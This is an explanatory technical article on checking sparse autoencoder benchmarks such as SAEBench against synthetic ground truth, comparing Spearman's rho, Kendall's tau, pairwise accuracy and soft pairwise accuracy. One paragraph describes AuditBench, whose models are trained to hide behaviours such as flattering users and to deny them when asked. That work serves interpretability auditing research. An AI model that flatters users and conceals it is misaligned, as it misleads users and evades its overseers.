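# Spearman rank correlation as a test of interpretability benchmarks, and its instability on small panels

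## Sparse autoencoders, their benchmarks and known ground truth

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person might understand. Benchmarks rank the many competing SAE designs, but these rankings are hard to check because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. One way to test a benchmark is to build artificial data from features fixed in advance and train a set of SAEs on it. Each SAE then gets one score from the benchmark and another from a comparison with the known features. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orderings agree, from +1 (same order) to -1 (reversed order). Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, applied this check to SAEBench, the de facto standard suite, and advised against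 two of its scores.

### What an SAE does

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the view that a model stores each concept as a direction in the space of these vectors. A model can store many more concepts than the space has dimensions if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. SAEs are meant to recover these directions.

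It does so in two steps. The encoder multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the result to zero. The entries of the resulting vector $h$ are the latents, and the hope is that each latent stands for one concept. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per latent:

$$h=\sigma(W_E x+b_E),\qquad \hat{x}=W_D h+b_D$$

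Column $j$ of $W_D$ is latent $j$'s direction. A latent "fires" on an input when its entry in $h$ is above zero, and L0 is the average number of latents that fire per input. Each of Chanin's SAEs for Gemma-2-2b has 32,768 latents. At an L0 of 50, such an SAE approximates an activation of 2,304 numbers as a sum of about 50 of those latents' directions. Training brings the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ closer to $x$ while keeping L0 low.

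Architectures differ mainly in how they hold it down. Five of them make up Chanin's synthetic panel:

- A standard SAE pays a penalty on the summed size of its latents (an L1 penalty).
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps only the largest activations in a batch of inputs, $k$ per input on average, so its L0 is simply $k$.
- A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the input several times over, from nested subsets of its latents, which pushes general concepts into the smallest subset.
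- A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It picks the latent that best fits the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what remains.

A latent that fires on text about weddings may track a concept the model uses, part of one, or a blend of two that often occur together. Determining which would require a list of the model's true features, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) identifies the lack of such a list as the reason SAEs are so hard to validate. Reconstruction error is easy to compute but a poor substitute. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) notes that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active per input, could in theory reconstruct everything without explaining any of it. There is also direct evidence against treating an SAE's latents as a list of the model's own features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained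 on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features.

### The SAEBench scores

Karvonen and colleagues responded to this with SAEBench, a set of tasks that a good SAE should do well on, whatever the true features turn out to be. Chanin audited the six scores meant to measure overall quality.

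Sparse probing uses texts with a yes-or-no label, such as whether the subject of a biography is a nurse. It averages each latent over the tokens of a text, finds the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between the "yes" and "no" texts, and fits a logistic regression (a simple classifier, here called a probe) on only those $k$ averages. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts, averaged over 35 tasks from five datasets.

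The sae-probes variant, added to the suite after publication, does the same with the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, which range from front-page headlines to logical entailment. Cross-validation sets the strength of the probe's L1 penalty by testing several values on held-out slices of the training data. In the original version, the probe uses the latents at the last token instead of an average over the text.

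Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a probe with a bias built in. Its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so a probe for profession learns to lean on gender. The procedure zeroes the $N$ latents most closely tied to gender, tests the probe on balanced data, and returns the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

$$\text{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{biased}}}$$

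Here the oracle is a probe trained directly on the intended concept. If the biased probe scores 0.60, the oracle scores 0.95, and the biased probe rises to 0.74 after the latents are removed, SCR is (0.74 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60), or 0.40. Accounts of the score differ on how the latents are chosen. Karvonen and colleagues pick them by their influence on a gender probe, while Chanin describes choosing them by difference in mean activation.

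Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, for instance five professions with one probe each. It zeroes the $N$ latents that matter most to one profession's probe. The result is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the other probes' accuracy. If the dentist probe's accuracy drops by 0.20 and the others drop by 0.03 on average, the result is 0.17.

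Automated interpretation, or autointerp, tests 1,000 randomly drawn latents. One language model writes a description of each latent from texts that activate it, and a judge model uses the description to predict which of 14 further text sequences will activate the latent. The score is the judge's accuracy. Four of the 14 sequences are chosen because they activate the latent, and the other ten are random. If none of the random sequences activates it, a judge that always answers "no" scores about 0.71, so the useful range of the score is narrower than 0 to 1.

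RAVEL uses facts about cities and Nobel laureates. It copies selected latent values from one entity, for example Tokyo, into the model's representation of another, such as Paris. It then checks whether the model now gives Japan as Paris's country (the cause score) and still gives French as its language (the isolation score). The disentanglement score is the mean of the two. Chanin's appendix appears to swap the names of isolation and disentanglement, but the numbers in the audit fit the original definition. On one SAE, a cause score of 0.676 and an isolation score of 0.736 average to the reported disentanglement score of 0.706.

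"Top-$k$" means the number of latents a probe may read, and "top-$N$" means the number of latents the procedure zeroes. Small values are the stricter test, since an SAE that spreads a concept over many latents will score badly. Karvonen and colleagues sweep $N$ up to 500 but report SCR and TPP mainly at $N=20$, because a person could still inspect that many latents by hand. Chanin treats $N=10$ as canonical. The $k$ of a BatchTopK SAE is a separate quantity that sets the SAE's L0.

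Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp use only the latents' activations, so their scores do not depend on the decoder's directions. When Chanin randomly shuffled those directions in a real SAE, these three scores did not change, while SCR, TPP and RAVEL collapsed.

### How SynthSAEBench-16k manufactures a ground truth

All six scores measure SAE quality indirectly, so testing whether they follow it requires SAEs whose quality is known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) supplies these by replacing the language model with a program that generates artificial activation vectors. The standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 feature directions, which are unit vectors in 768 dimensions. The directions start out random, and a short optimisation then pushes them as far apart as the space allows. Because there are 21 times as many directions as dimensions, they cannot all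 be perpendicular, and a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that this matches the crowding a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b.

To produce one activation vector, the program first selects which features fire. Firing rates follow a Zipfian law, as word frequencies do. The rate for feature number $i$ falls off as $i^{-0.5}$, from 40% of inputs for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. The program samples 16,384 correlated Gaussian numbers, one per feature, and a feature fires when its number exceeds the threshold that gives the right rate. The correlations come from 25 shared random factors, so some features tend to fire together, as concepts do in text.

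Next comes the hierarchy. There are 128 trees, in which every parent has four children down to depth three. That makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features per tree and 10,880 in all, with the other 5,504 features standing outside any tree. A child can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and if several siblings would fire at once the program keeps one at random. Each surviving feature then gets a strength $c_i$, around 5 for common features and 4 for rare ones, with a child's strength scaled by its parent's. The activation vector is the sum of the firing directions plus a constant:

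$$x=\sum_i c_i d_i+b$$

On average, about 34 features fire per vector. An SAE trains only on the vectors $x$ and has no access to the directions $d_i$, as with a language model. The experimenter, however, can look up which features fired and how strongly.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. The designers made it this narrow deliberately because they expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than real models have features. Chanin assumes that training an SAE of this width makes it learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, though nothing in the construction guarantees this. Chanin calls these features "in-sae" and the other 12,288 "out-of-sae".

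Two findings suggest the data are a fair test. First, supervised probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the raw vectors detected the 4,096 most common features almost perfectly, with a mean F1 of 0.974 (F1 is a detection score from 0 to 1). The best SAE reached about 0.88, so current SAEs miss some information that is present in the vectors. Second, SAEs trained on the synthetic data reproduce several patterns known from language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but do well on probing. However, Chanin also co-authored SAEBench, so one person helped produce the benchmark, the ground truth and the audit that compares them.

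### GT-MCC and GT-F1

Knowing the true features still leaves open what it means to recover them. SynthSAEBench offers two main measures, and Chanin's audit uses both.

GT-MCC, the mean correlation coefficient against ground truth, compares directions. Let $w_j$ be the decoder direction of latent $j$, scaled to length one, with $L$ latents and $M$ true features. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, pairs latents with features one to one so that the total absolute cosine similarity is as large as possible. GT-MCC is the average over the pairs:

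$$\text{GT-MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,M)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{matching}}|w_j^{\top}d_i|$$

GT-F1 compares firing. Each latent acts as a detector for the true feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{hits}}{2\times\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}}$$

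GT-F1 is the average over latents.

A toy case with three features shows both at work. Let features A, B and C point along the three axes of ordinary space. Latent 1 has learned A exactly and latent 3 has learned C exactly, but latent 2 points along (0.8, 0.6, 0), a blend of A and B. The absolute cosine similarities are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
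| Latent 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Latent 2 is closest to A, but pairing latent 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C gives a total of 2.6, while pairing latent 2 with A and latent 1 with B gives only 1.8. GT-MCC is therefore 2.6/3, or 0.87.

The example for GT-F1 uses ten inputs. Feature A is present on inputs 1 to 4, feature B on inputs 5 and 6, and feature C on inputs 7 and 8.

| Latent | Best match | Fires on | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
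|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 2 | A | 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 3 | C | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

The average is 0.60. Latent 2 scores low partly because GT-F1 and GT-MCC pair latents differently. GT-F1 pairs every latent with its own best match, even if another latent has the same one, so latent 2 counts as a detector of A. Under GT-MCC's one-to-one pairing, it would count as a detector of B, which would raise its F1 to 0.80 and the average to 0.77.

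If the firing thresholds are lowered and the decoder is unchanged, latent 1 might also fire on inputs 4, 5 and 6, latent 2 on 7 and 8, and latent 3 on 1 and 2. L0 then rises from 1.0 to 1.7. Latent 1 now fires on every input containing A, but also on two inputs without it. The three F1 values become 0.80, 0.22 and 0.50, with an average of 0.51. GT-MCC is still 0.87 because its formula doesn't use firings. This is the basic reason the two measures diverge as L0 rises. Extra firings raise recall but lower precision, and past some point GT-F1 has to fall, while GT-MCC changes only if training at a higher L0 produces different decoder directions.

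Trained SAEs behave much like the toy. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, the benchmark's documentation page, gives these means over repeated training runs:

| Architecture | GT-F1, L0 = 20 | GT-F1, L0 = 25 | GT-MCC, L0 = 20 | GT-MCC, L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.746 | 0.793 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.757 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.753 |
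| Standard | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.604 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.675 | 0.693 |

GT-MCC goes up in every row. GT-F1 drops for three architectures, with large drops for BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Over the wider L0 range from 15 to 45, Chanin found that GT-F1 fell steadily for every architecture except Matryoshka, whose GT-F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. GT-MCC rose gently or levelled off over the same range.

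For some architectures, GT-F1 peaks at an L0 below 25, even though the 4,096 most common features account for about 25 firings per vector. Decode Research attributes this to feature absorption, a known fault in which the latent for a parent feature does not fire whenever a child's latent is already firing. An SAE with this fault needs fewer firings than the true count.

GT-MCC and GT-F1 rank the SAEs differently. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK comes first by GT-MCC and Matryoshka by GT-F1. Matching Pursuit scores higher than the standard SAE on GT-MCC but lower on GT-F1. No benchmark can therefore have a perfect rank correlation with both measures, and Chanin counts a benchmark as a success if it agrees with either one.

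Any direction in 768 dimensions lies fairly close to one of 16,384 others, so even an SAE with random decoder directions would get a GT-MCC near 0.15 rather than 0, judging by the typical overlap between neighbouring features. The perfect oracle, an artificial SAE that Chanin built from the first 4,096 true directions, scores exactly 1 on both measures.

### How far the ground truth can be trusted

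The main limit of SynthSAEBench is its assumption that every feature is a single direction and every activation is a sum of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that this may not hold for all concepts in a real model. Some may lie on a curved surface instead of a line, and nobody yet has a good way to score an SAE on those. The benchmark's settings are also guesses, because no one knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go.

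They defend the data as a lower bound, because an SAE architecture that fails where the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work where it may not hold. This is a good argument about architectures, but less obviously a good one about benchmarks, because a score could track quality on tidy linear features and fail to track it on messier ones, or possibly the reverse. Synthetic vectors also come with no text and no language model, so autointerp and RAVEL cannot run on them, and only the probing, SCR and TPP scores have synthetic counterparts.

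Researchers have also tried other reference standards, which vary in how well they qualify as ground truth. Labelled data comes closest. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences generated from a grammar that fixes each one's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, so the labels are correct by construction. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches the latents of image-model SAEs to attributes that people marked in photographs. Such labels describe the input, but the network may not represent the input in those terms, and Klotz and colleagues call their annotations a proxy for human judgment. Mueller and colleagues found that most latents responded to only one of their concepts, but steering a concept's best latent often shifted several unrelated concepts in the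 output. They also use "MCC" to mean the correlation between a latent's activations and a concept's labels, so their values are not comparable with GT-MCC.

Planted behaviours provide a different kind of ground truth, because the experimenter knows what a model was trained to do but not necessarily what it learned. *AuditBench* (2026), a typical case, supplies 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, and to deny it when asked. It credits tools that help an investigator find the behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened AuditBench models for how clearly each showed its documented behaviour, then used seven. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results on planted behaviours can vary a good deal with the training method, and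 that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Even a reliable behaviour does not show which internal directions produce it, so experimenters cannot use it to grade an SAE latent by latent.

The weakest standard for checking a benchmark is another benchmark. *CE-Bench* (2025), for example, cites close agreement with SAEBench rankings as evidence of its reliability. Such agreement shows that the two scores move together, but they may well share a flaw.

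Among these benchmarks, SynthSAEBench comes closest to having ground truth, because the feature directions and firings are known exactly and cover every latent. However, the features come from a program rather than a language model.

### Three kinds of seed

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and different seeds give different random choices. Random choices affect the comparison between benchmark and ground truth at three points.

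The training seed controls the randomness in training an SAE, mainly its starting weights, so changing the seed produces a new SAE. Paulo and Belrose varied this seed when they found so few shared features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) somewhat qualify that finding in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They report that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction, and that the unstable ones reflect a reproducible low-dimensional structure that each SAE divides up differently. Overall quality can therefore vary less across seeds than the individual latents do. In Decode Research's results, the GT-F1 of BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 25 has a standard deviation of only 0.001 across training runs.

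The evaluation seed controls the random choices in a benchmark run on an existing SAE. In autointerp, for instance, it determines which 1,000 latents the language model describes. Any change in the score under a new evaluation seed is measurement noise, because the SAE is the same. Chanin measured this noise by running each benchmark on published SAEs with five evaluation seeds.

Only the synthetic benchmarks have a task-generation seed. Their questions take forms such as "is feature 1,347 firing in this vector?" or "can the SAE separate feature 2,688 from its three siblings?". The seed determines which features the questions ask about and which 60,000 activation vectors form the pool for all the examples. Changing it changes the test for every SAE in the panel, but not the SAEs themselves or their ground-truth quality. Chanin used three task-generation seeds for the main synthetic panel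 and one for each variant of the synthetic data.

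## Why the two rankings are compared with Spearman's coefficient

People use a benchmark to choose between SAEs, so it has to put them in the right order. The score and the true quality are on different scales, and the relation between them need not be linear. Spearman's rank correlation, or rho, is suitable because it compares only the order of the SAEs on each.

### How well the argument holds

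Chanin describes SAE design as progressing through small comparisons, such as between two sparsity penalties, with later work building on whichever variant won. The audit's criterion is therefore that a benchmark score be "monotone" in true quality, meaning that a better SAE never scores lower than a worse one. With no ties, rho equals 1 exactly when this holds.

A developer comparing two variants needs only that one comparison to be right, and the variants are usually similar. Spearman's coefficient, however, covers every pair in the panel, including pairs so different that almost any benchmark would order them correctly. Some decisions also require more than a ranking. If a new architecture takes twice as long to train, the developer needs to know how much better it is.

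Subtracting a cosine similarity such as GT-MCC from a probing accuracy would be meaningless because the two are on different scales. By contrast, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) predicts a language model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a small subset of the questions. The prediction and the true score share a scale, so the paper reports the typical size of the error as well as rank correlations. These two measures can disagree. If every prediction is five points too high, the models are still ranked perfectly. Predictions within half a point of the truth can nevertheless put models in the wrong order if their true scores are closer together than that.

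The relationship between probing accuracy and true quality is also likely to be curved, because accuracy cannot exceed 1 and so has to flatten as SAEs improve. For example, five imaginary SAEs might have true qualities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and probing accuracies of 0.70, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.985. The accuracies rank the SAEs correctly, but Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, is only 0.78. Rho is 1 because it depends only on the order. The drawback is that rho ignores the gaps between the scores, which in this example show that the benchmark barely separates the best four SAEs.

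### Calculating rho, tau and pairwise accuracy

Pearson's correlation between two sets of numbers $x$ and $y$ is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

where $a_i$ is how far the $i$-th value of $x$ lies above the average of $x$ (negative if it lies below), and $b_i$ is the same for $y$. Spearman's rho is the same formula applied to ranks: the best SAE gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on, separately for true quality and for benchmark score. If there are no ties, the formula simplifies to

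$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of SAEs and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of SAE $i$. The following example uses invented numbers for six SAEs.

| SAE | True quality | Benchmark score | True rank | Benchmark rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.90 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.85 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
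| E | 0.65 | 0.86 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.60 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or 0.886.

Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy compare the SAEs in pairs. Six SAEs form 15 pairs, and the benchmark orders 13 of them correctly and reverses the other two (B and C, D and E). Pairwise accuracy is the share of correct pairs, 13/15 or 0.867. Tau is the number of correct pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total, which gives (13 − 2)/15 or 0.733. Without ties, tau is always twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. Pearson's $r$ on the raw scores is 0.94. These three values and Spearman's rho all come from the same benchmark with the same two mistakes, so a tau of 0.73 in one paper is not evidence of worse agreement than a rho of 0.89 in another.

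The shortcut formula is wrong when there are ties. Tied SAEs share the average of the ranks they occupy, so if the benchmark gave A to E the same score, each would get rank 3. The shortcut would then return 0.714, while Pearson's formula on the ranks gives the correct value, 0.655. If a benchmark gives every SAE the same score, the shortcut returns 0.5 whatever the size of the panel, although the true rho is undefined because the benchmark's ranks do not vary. Exact ties are rare among scores that average many items, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) notes for machine-translation systems, but rounding can create them, especially when most SAEs score within a narrow range. Tau has a version that corrects for ties, tau-b.

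### How the measures weigh mistakes

Rho is also a count of reversed pairs, but a weighted one. Without ties, the shortcut formula is equivalent to

$$\rho=1-\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}\sum_{\text{reversed pairs}} g$$

where $g$ is the distance between the two SAEs in the true ranking. In the example, both reversed pairs are neighbours, so the sum is 2 and rho is again 0.886. Reversing the best and the worst of six SAEs adds 5 to the sum, while reversing two neighbours adds 1. Tau and pairwise accuracy charge the same for every reversed pair.

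The table shows the effect for some other invented orderings of the same six SAEs.

| Benchmark ranks of A, B, C, D, E, F | Rho | Tau | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 6 | 0.886 | 0.733 | 13 of 15 |
| 3, 2, 1, 6, 4, 5 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 10 of 15 |
| 6, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.143 | 0.333 | 10 of 15 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.943 | 0.867 | 14 of 15 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5 | 0.943 | 0.867 | 14 of 15 |

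A benchmark that shuffles SAEs within the top half and within the bottom half (3, 2, 1, 6, 4, 5) reverses five pairs. A benchmark that puts the best SAE last but keeps the others in order (6, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5) also reverses five. Kendall's tau is 0.333 for both, but Spearman's rho is 0.600 for the first and 0.143 for the second.

Rho is the better choice if mistaking an excellent SAE for a terrible one is worse than confusing two similar ones. Pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret. It is the probability that the benchmark favours the better of two SAEs drawn at random from the panel, which a developer might want to know. Guessing gives 0.5. A rho of 0.6 has no comparably simple interpretation. Tau gives the same information as pairwise accuracy on a scale from −1 to +1.

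Pearson's $r$ is preferable when the sizes of the differences matter and the relation is nearly linear. Its main weakness is that one extreme case can dominate it. Suppose F were a broken SAE with a true quality of 0.10 and a benchmark score of 0.20. Then $r$ would rise from 0.94 to 0.99, although the benchmark would be no better at distinguishing A to E. Rho and tau would not change, because F was already last in both rankings. This matters for SAE panels because some, such as Chanin's, include deliberately broken SAEs.

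### What rho leaves out

A benchmark can rank SAEs correctly by margins too small to trust. If six SAEs score 0.9951, 0.9952 and so on up to 0.9956, in the correct order, rho is 1. But if a new evaluation seed typically shifts each score by 0.002, that order was luck, and another run would probably produce a different one. Sparse probing comes close to this in Chanin's audit, where single-feature accuracy at $k=16$ is above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while GT-MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79.

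Spearman's coefficient also ignores the size of differences in true quality. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the coefficient by the same amount whether their true qualities differ by 0.001 or by 0.2. The first swap would hardly matter, but the second could lead a research group to pursue the wrong architecture.

Rho is also the same whether a given mistake falls among the best SAEs or the worst. In the table above, swapping A with B and swapping E with F both give 0.943, but only the swap at the top would mislead someone looking for the best SAE. In a larger panel, a serious mistake at the top can barely lower rho. Chanin found that SCR at its canonical setting placed the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With the oracle and the three degraded controls, the panel has 39 members. If that were the benchmark's only mistake, rho would still be 0.987.

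Finally, rho is a poor summary of a relation that rises and then falls. Suppose seven SAEs, in increasing order of quality, score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Rho is exactly 0, even though quality completely determines the score. A rho of 0 fairly measures the benchmark's usefulness for choosing among all seven, but it doesn't show that the benchmark ranks the four weakest SAEs in the correct order and the four strongest in reverse.

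This could easily happen with SAEs, since the GT-F1 of Matryoshka SAEs rises and then falls as L0 increases. A benchmark score that kept rising with L0 would rank the SAEs in the same order as GT-F1 below the peak and in the opposite order above it, and a single rho over the whole range would combine the two. A scatter plot of score against quality would show the bend, along with any saturation or misplaced oracle.

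### The same check in disentanglement research

Researchers working on "disentangled" image models faced much the same problem some years before SAEs became popular. They wanted a network to encode factors such as an object's shape, colour and position in separate units. On artificial images the factors are known, so metrics that use the labels can measure success. Most real image collections have no such labels, so the researchers needed to know whether a score that did not use them could identify the good models.

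In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They computed rank correlations between label-free scores, such as reconstruction error, and six metrics that used the labels. They found some correlations but no clear pattern, and concluded that choosing models without labels remained unsolved. Except for Modularity, the label-based metrics mostly agreed with one another, though how strongly depended on the dataset.

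They also tested selection directly, whereas a correlation tests it only indirectly. They picked the training settings that scored best on one metric and dataset, then compared the resulting model with a randomly chosen one. With a new random seed but the same metric and dataset, the selected settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. When both the metric and the dataset were chosen again at random, this fell to 54.9%, barely better than chance. This kind of test is closer to how a developer uses a benchmark than any coefficient over a whole panel, but it requires many trained models.

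Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) were more successful in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. Their score rates a model by how closely its units match those of other models trained with the same settings but different seeds, assuming that good models resemble each other while bad ones fail in different ways. Across 3,600 models trained on two fully labelled datasets, the score's average Spearman correlation with four label-based metrics was 0.54, or 0.60 when each model was also compared with models trained with other settings.

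These values are less modest when compared with the agreement among the label-based metrics themselves, which averaged 0.67. If those metrics produce different rankings, a score cannot match all of them, and a rho well below 1 may be close to the best available. The same applies to SAE benchmarks, because GT-MCC and GT-F1 rank SAEs differently.

The correlations behind the average also varied widely. For one type of model, the correlation between Duan and colleagues' score and one of the metrics was 0.40 on one dataset and 0.81 on the other. *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (2019) later found only weak correlations between this score and the label-based metrics on another set of models. This was not a neutral check, because the paper was promoting a rival selection method, which did better in its tests. Still, a high rho on one set of models evidently did not guarantee a high rho on another.

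### How translation researchers choose a measure

Machine translation has the longest record of this kind of check. Researchers compare automatic metrics, which score translations cheaply, with human ratings, which they treat as the truth, and call the comparison meta-evaluation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a shared task on it since 2008. The translation systems correspond to the SAEs in Chanin's panel, and these panels are small too. In the 2023 and 2024 data in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), each language pair had 12 to 26 systems.

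Over the years the field has used Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients to compare whole systems. Confidence in Pearson's $r$ suffered in 2020, when a study showed how strongly outlying systems affect it, according to Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*. Pairwise accuracy followed in 2021. In 2024 WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation* (2024) had introduced:

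$$\text{SPA}=\binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^{h}_{ij}-p^{m}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of systems. The value $p^h_{ij}$ comes from a statistical test of whether system $i$ is better than system $j$ according to the human ratings, and $p^m_{ij}$ comes from the same test on the metric's scores. A value near 0 is strong evidence that $i$ is better, and a value near 0.5 means there is little evidence that either is better.

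Suppose the human value is 0.01 and the metric's is 0.40. Both favour system $i$, so ordinary pairwise accuracy gives a full point. SPA gives only 0.61 because the metric's result is far less certain. If the values are instead 0.48 and 0.53, they favour different systems, but only slightly. Pairwise accuracy then gives zero, while SPA gives 0.95. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation* argues that pairwise accuracy is in effect SPA with added noise, because it scores every near-tie as either full agreement or full disagreement.

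Applying SPA to SAE benchmarks would help with saturation. Synthetic data leave little doubt about which of two SAEs is better, so the value computed from the ground truth would usually be close to 0 or 1. A saturated benchmark would have values near 0.5 and would score about half a point per pair, the same as guessing, even if its scores happened to put the SAEs in the right order. The calculation requires scores for individual tasks because its test reshuffles them, but the synthetic probing suite has 92 tasks that could be used.

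In practice, SPA and ordinary pairwise accuracy give similar values. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, computed both for the metrics in that year's task, and no metric's result changed by more than 0.033. SPA had more statistical power, sorting the metrics into 20 significantly different groups, compared with 10 for pairwise accuracy. They chose ranking-based measures because these assume the least about the shapes of the two score distributions. They note that a linear measure captures the size of differences but assumes a constant slope and is vulnerable to outliers.

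The 2026 task kept SPA for comparing whole systems. For individual passages, or segments, it used Pairwise Difference Pearson, according to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on translation models. This measure brings back Pearson's formula and applies it to the differences between systems' scores on the same segment, where the size of a difference matters. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) describes a related task on speech translation that uses SPA for systems and Kendall's tau-b for segments.

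Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, say that a good measure of this kind should give a quantity that people can interpret, distinguish between metrics, and produce stable rankings. Their own measure replaces agreement with an estimate of the share of human ratings that a metric can save when researchers combine its scores with a smaller number of ratings. A value of 0.4 means about 40% fewer ratings for the same precision. The formula squares a correlation, so a metric that ranks translations backwards can still score well. This makes sense for their purpose, because the human ratings correct the metric's bias. It would be a bad way to judge an SAE benchmark, because the benchmark's users have no ground truth to correct it with and would pick the wrong SAE.

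The choice of panel still influences the result when the formula changes. Shayegh and Kazemi point out that human ratings of translations combine accuracy of meaning with fluency, and that whichever varies more among the chosen systems dominates the overall ranking. Even under SPA, a metric sensitive to meaning will therefore look better on a panel whose systems differ mainly in accuracy of meaning.

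## What the correlations showed for SAEBench

Chanin's synthetic test provides evidence for sparse probing as a measure of quality and strong evidence against TPP. SCR is a fairly good guide to quality when the procedure zeroes ten latents, but it is misleading when the procedure zeroes 500.

### The panel and its tasks

The panel has 35 trained SAEs, one for each combination of five architectures and seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. Each has 4,096 latents and was trained on 200 million synthetic vectors. Chanin added the perfect oracle, along with three degraded controls made from the JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 25. One control has random weights, another has random weights and a threshold that brings L0 back to about 25, and the third has shuffled decoder directions. The correlations below cover only trained SAEs unless noted otherwise.

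Each benchmark needed a synthetic version. For sparse probing, Chanin built 92 yes-or-no tasks. Some test whether a single feature is firing, and others test for a combination, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". The combinations represent human concepts that a model may store in pieces. For example, a model could store "the letter L" as one feature for the capital and another for the lower-case letter.

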